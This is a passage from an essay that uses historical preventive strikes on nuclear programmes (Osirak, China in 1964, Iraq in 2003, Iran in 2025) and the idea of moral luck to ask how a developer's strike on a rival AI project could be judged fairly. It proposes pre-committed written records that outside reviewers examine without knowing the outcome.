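Clarity requires changing one cause at a time, but *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) objects that it is hard to hold everything else equal. For example, if Israel hadn't bombed an Iraqi reactor, Iraq's relations with its nuclear suppliers would have been different. Some scholars find several of the criteria unrealistically strict. The criteria still help expose weak arguments, even if they can't show which alternative would have happened.

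### Israel's attack on Osirak

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Defenders of the raid often say that Iraq would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon by the Gulf War in 1991. Israel could plausibly have decided against the raid, since its officials disagreed about it beforehand. The rest of the claim is harder to defend, because Saddam Hussein would have had to commit to a weapon, the reactor would have had to produce enough plutonium, and inspectors and the foreign suppliers of the reactor's fuel would have had to miss this or tolerate it.

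The evidence for those steps is poor. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises research showing that Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting in 1981 and that the reactor wasn't well designed for a weapons programme. That research, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), used sources that weren't available before the 2003 invasion. It concludes that the attack set off the secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

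Critics of the raid also have to guess what would have happened without it. Saddam was at war with Iran and might have started a weapons programme eventually anyway. But the order of events supports Braut-Hegghammer's account, and a loosely organised programme was probably easier to watch than a secret one.

The raid's reputation also depends on when one judges it. In 1982 it looked like a success because the reactor was gone. In the summer of 1990 it would have looked much worse to anyone who knew about the secret programme. Then Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed, and had to admit inspectors who dismantled the programme. Israel's ministers couldn't have predicted this in 1981, so they deserve no credit for it.

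Iraq tried harder after its nuclear programme was attacked, but Syria apparently didn't after 2007, so attacks don't always have that effect. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on nuclear facilities as relatively rare, which leaves too few cases for reliable statistics. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that attacks may halt a programme for a time, but that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. It also warns that driving a programme underground can create a false sense of security. A developer that disabled a rival's best-known data centre could be falsely reassured in the same way if the rival's government moved the work to a secret site and gave it more money.

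### China's bomb, 1963–64

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided not to. President Kennedy saw a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or Soviet acceptance of an American attack, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only buy time. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

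China hasn't used a nuclear weapon in the six decades since its 1964 test, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of it. This is better evidence about the risk than a quiet period after a strike would have been, because the feared danger had a chance to appear. But it doesn't prove that the risk was small, since the world may have been lucky. Restraint also had a drawback, because China later helped Pakistan with its nuclear weapons programme, and an attack in 1964 might have delayed or prevented that.

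Anyone who argues that the United States should have attacked has to explain how it would have found all the important facilities, avoided a wider war, and kept China from rebuilding. American analysts didn't understand the programme well. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. The advisers' decision looks sound even if we ignore what happened afterwards, because an attack offered an uncertain delay at the risk of a large war.

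### The invasion of Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is easier to judge in one respect, because the occupying forces could look for the weapons. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Being wrong about the stockpiles doesn't by itself make the decision to invade unreasonable. If officials had put the chance that the stockpiles existed at 80 percent on good evidence, they should still have expected to be wrong one time in five.

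Analysts had some reasons to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and the secret programme discovered after the Gulf War was larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. Having underestimated Iraq once, analysts were probably too ready to assume that it was hiding something again.

The strongest criticism of the invasion, and one that doesn't depend on hindsight, is that it cut off inspections that could have tested the main claim within months. Its defenders have never identified a danger that would have become unmanageable in that time.

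Some defenders of the invasion say Saddam would have rebuilt his programmes once sanctions ended, and the Iraq Survey Group found that he hoped to. But this argument compares the invasion with an Iraq no longer under sanctions or inspection, rather than with the Iraq that inspectors were watching. Leaving Saddam in power didn't require lifting sanctions or withdrawing the inspectors, so defenders need to explain separately why both would have happened.

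### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". In an early assessment that leaked within days, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the programme had been delayed by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

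These estimates mostly concern how long Iran would need to restore what it had lost. They are less informative about whether it would try to build a weapon. American intelligence had assessed in March 2025 that Iran wasn't building one, so the strikes could have delayed or prompted a decision to build one, as at Osirak. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. After the attack, international inspectors could no longer verify where that uranium was.

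The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, which suggests they didn't think the first strikes had ended the threat. A supporter could answer that those strikes were meant only to buy time. The second campaign also makes the first harder to judge, because nobody can now see what Iran would have done if the attacks had stopped in June 2025.

Any verdict on these strikes is provisional. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak appeared thirty years after the raid and depended on Iraqi sources. Historians have nothing comparable for Iran yet, and measurements of damaged buildings can't replace evidence about what Iran's leaders intended.

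### Moral luck

Suppose two developers carry out equally reckless strikes, and only one of them causes a war. Most people would blame that developer more, although the difference was luck. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem *moral luck* in 1976. In Nagel's example, a driver who neglects his brakes may kill a child who runs into the road, while an equally careless driver who meets nobody goes home without thinking about it.

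Some people argue that luck shouldn't affect blame because people should answer only for what they control. Nagel saw that this principle is hard to limit to outcomes, since people also don't fully control their characters or whether they ever face a terrible choice. By the same principle, a company that never had a dangerous model can't take much credit for not misusing one.

There are practical reasons to punish people more when they cause more harm. Baron and Hershey point out that it is often hard to learn what someone knew, and that serious harm can be a clue to negligence. Punishing worse results more severely as a general rule may also set clearer precedents.

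Blame and the duty to repair harm should be judged separately. A developer's blame should depend on the evidence it had, the care it took and the risks it accepted, so two developers that acted alike on the same evidence deserve the same criticism, even if only one of them caused a war. But that one owes its victims help, just as a driver who hits a child has duties to the family. Punishing only failures would also encourage risk-taking, because a developer taking a 3 percent risk of catastrophe could expect to escape punishment 97 percent of the time.

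### A written record

A fair judgement therefore needs evidence of what the developer believed before it knew the result. The simplest way to get this is to require a written record before any first use. Here is how it might look for a rival that is about to release a dangerous system:

| Entry | Example | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat estimate | A 20 percent chance that the system will cause deadly power cuts within 90 days of its release on 14 May | Whether the evidence supported the figure, and who disagreed |
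| Options rejected | No further warning, because the rival ignored warnings on 3 and 9 April | Whether anyone sent the warnings, and which options are missing |
| What would change the decision | A two-week delay to the release, or a test showing that the system can't reach power networks | Whether anyone looked for this evidence |
| What would show it was wrong | Files showing that the rival had cancelled the release, or a larger secret project within a year | Whether either turned up |

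A developer is most likely to leave out the last two entries. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrote down their main judgements about Iraq, including a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau on the nuclear programme. This helped later investigators see who had been wrong and why. But the estimate didn't specify what inspectors would have to find, or fail to find, for the government to call off an invasion.

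The developer should give the record to someone outside the company before it acts. If the record has to stay secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Anyone who later sees the record can recalculate the code and check that nobody has changed the record.

Outsiders should then review the record in two stages. In the first, they judge the decision without knowing how it turned out. The students in Fischhoff's study couldn't ignore an outcome they knew, even when he told them to, so it is better to withhold the result from reviewers than to ask them to forget it. The result can't be withheld once a strike is in the news, but a panel could write its first judgement before the strike or within hours of it. In the second stage, reviewers compare the record with what investigators have found and apply the rules for counterfactuals to the developer's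 claims about what it prevented.

The panel should also review strikes that seem to have gone well and decisions not to strike. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If the panel reviews only disasters, a developer could take the same bad risk several times before anyone examines its reasoning.

### What the record can't detect

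There is little evidence that writing down a prediction reduces bias. Many scientists now register their hypotheses and methods before a study, partly to avoid hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered their work found their results neither more nor less expected than the others did. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, also notes that preregistration spread despite a lack of evidence that it prevents bias.

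These findings give reason to doubt that a record will help a developer remember its own decision more honestly. They give less reason to doubt that a record helps outside reviewers, who can compare it with what the developer says later. But it only helps if someone makes that comparison.

A developer that expects a review may also write the record to impress the reviewers. It could exaggerate the threat, list only weak alternatives, or choose a test of the decision that it is almost certain to pass. Reviewers can catch some of this by reading the original intelligence and internal messages, but they will struggle to detect doubts that the team avoided putting in writing.

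Reviewers also can't easily spot a mistake they share with the developer. If everyone relies on the same false intelligence report, the record will look careful and the reviewers will approve the decision. An option that neither the developer nor the reviewers knew about won't appear among the rejected options.

A single case can't show whether a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe was right, because the estimate allows for either outcome. Reviewers need many forecasts to tell whether a developer's 20 percent predictions come true about 20 percent of the time. The developer could help by recording smaller predictions it can check before acting, such as when the rival will start its next test. If several of these turned out wrong, it would have good reason to distrust the 20 percent estimate. Getting them right would be only modestly reassuring, since a rival's schedule is much easier to predict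 than a catastrophe that has never happened.
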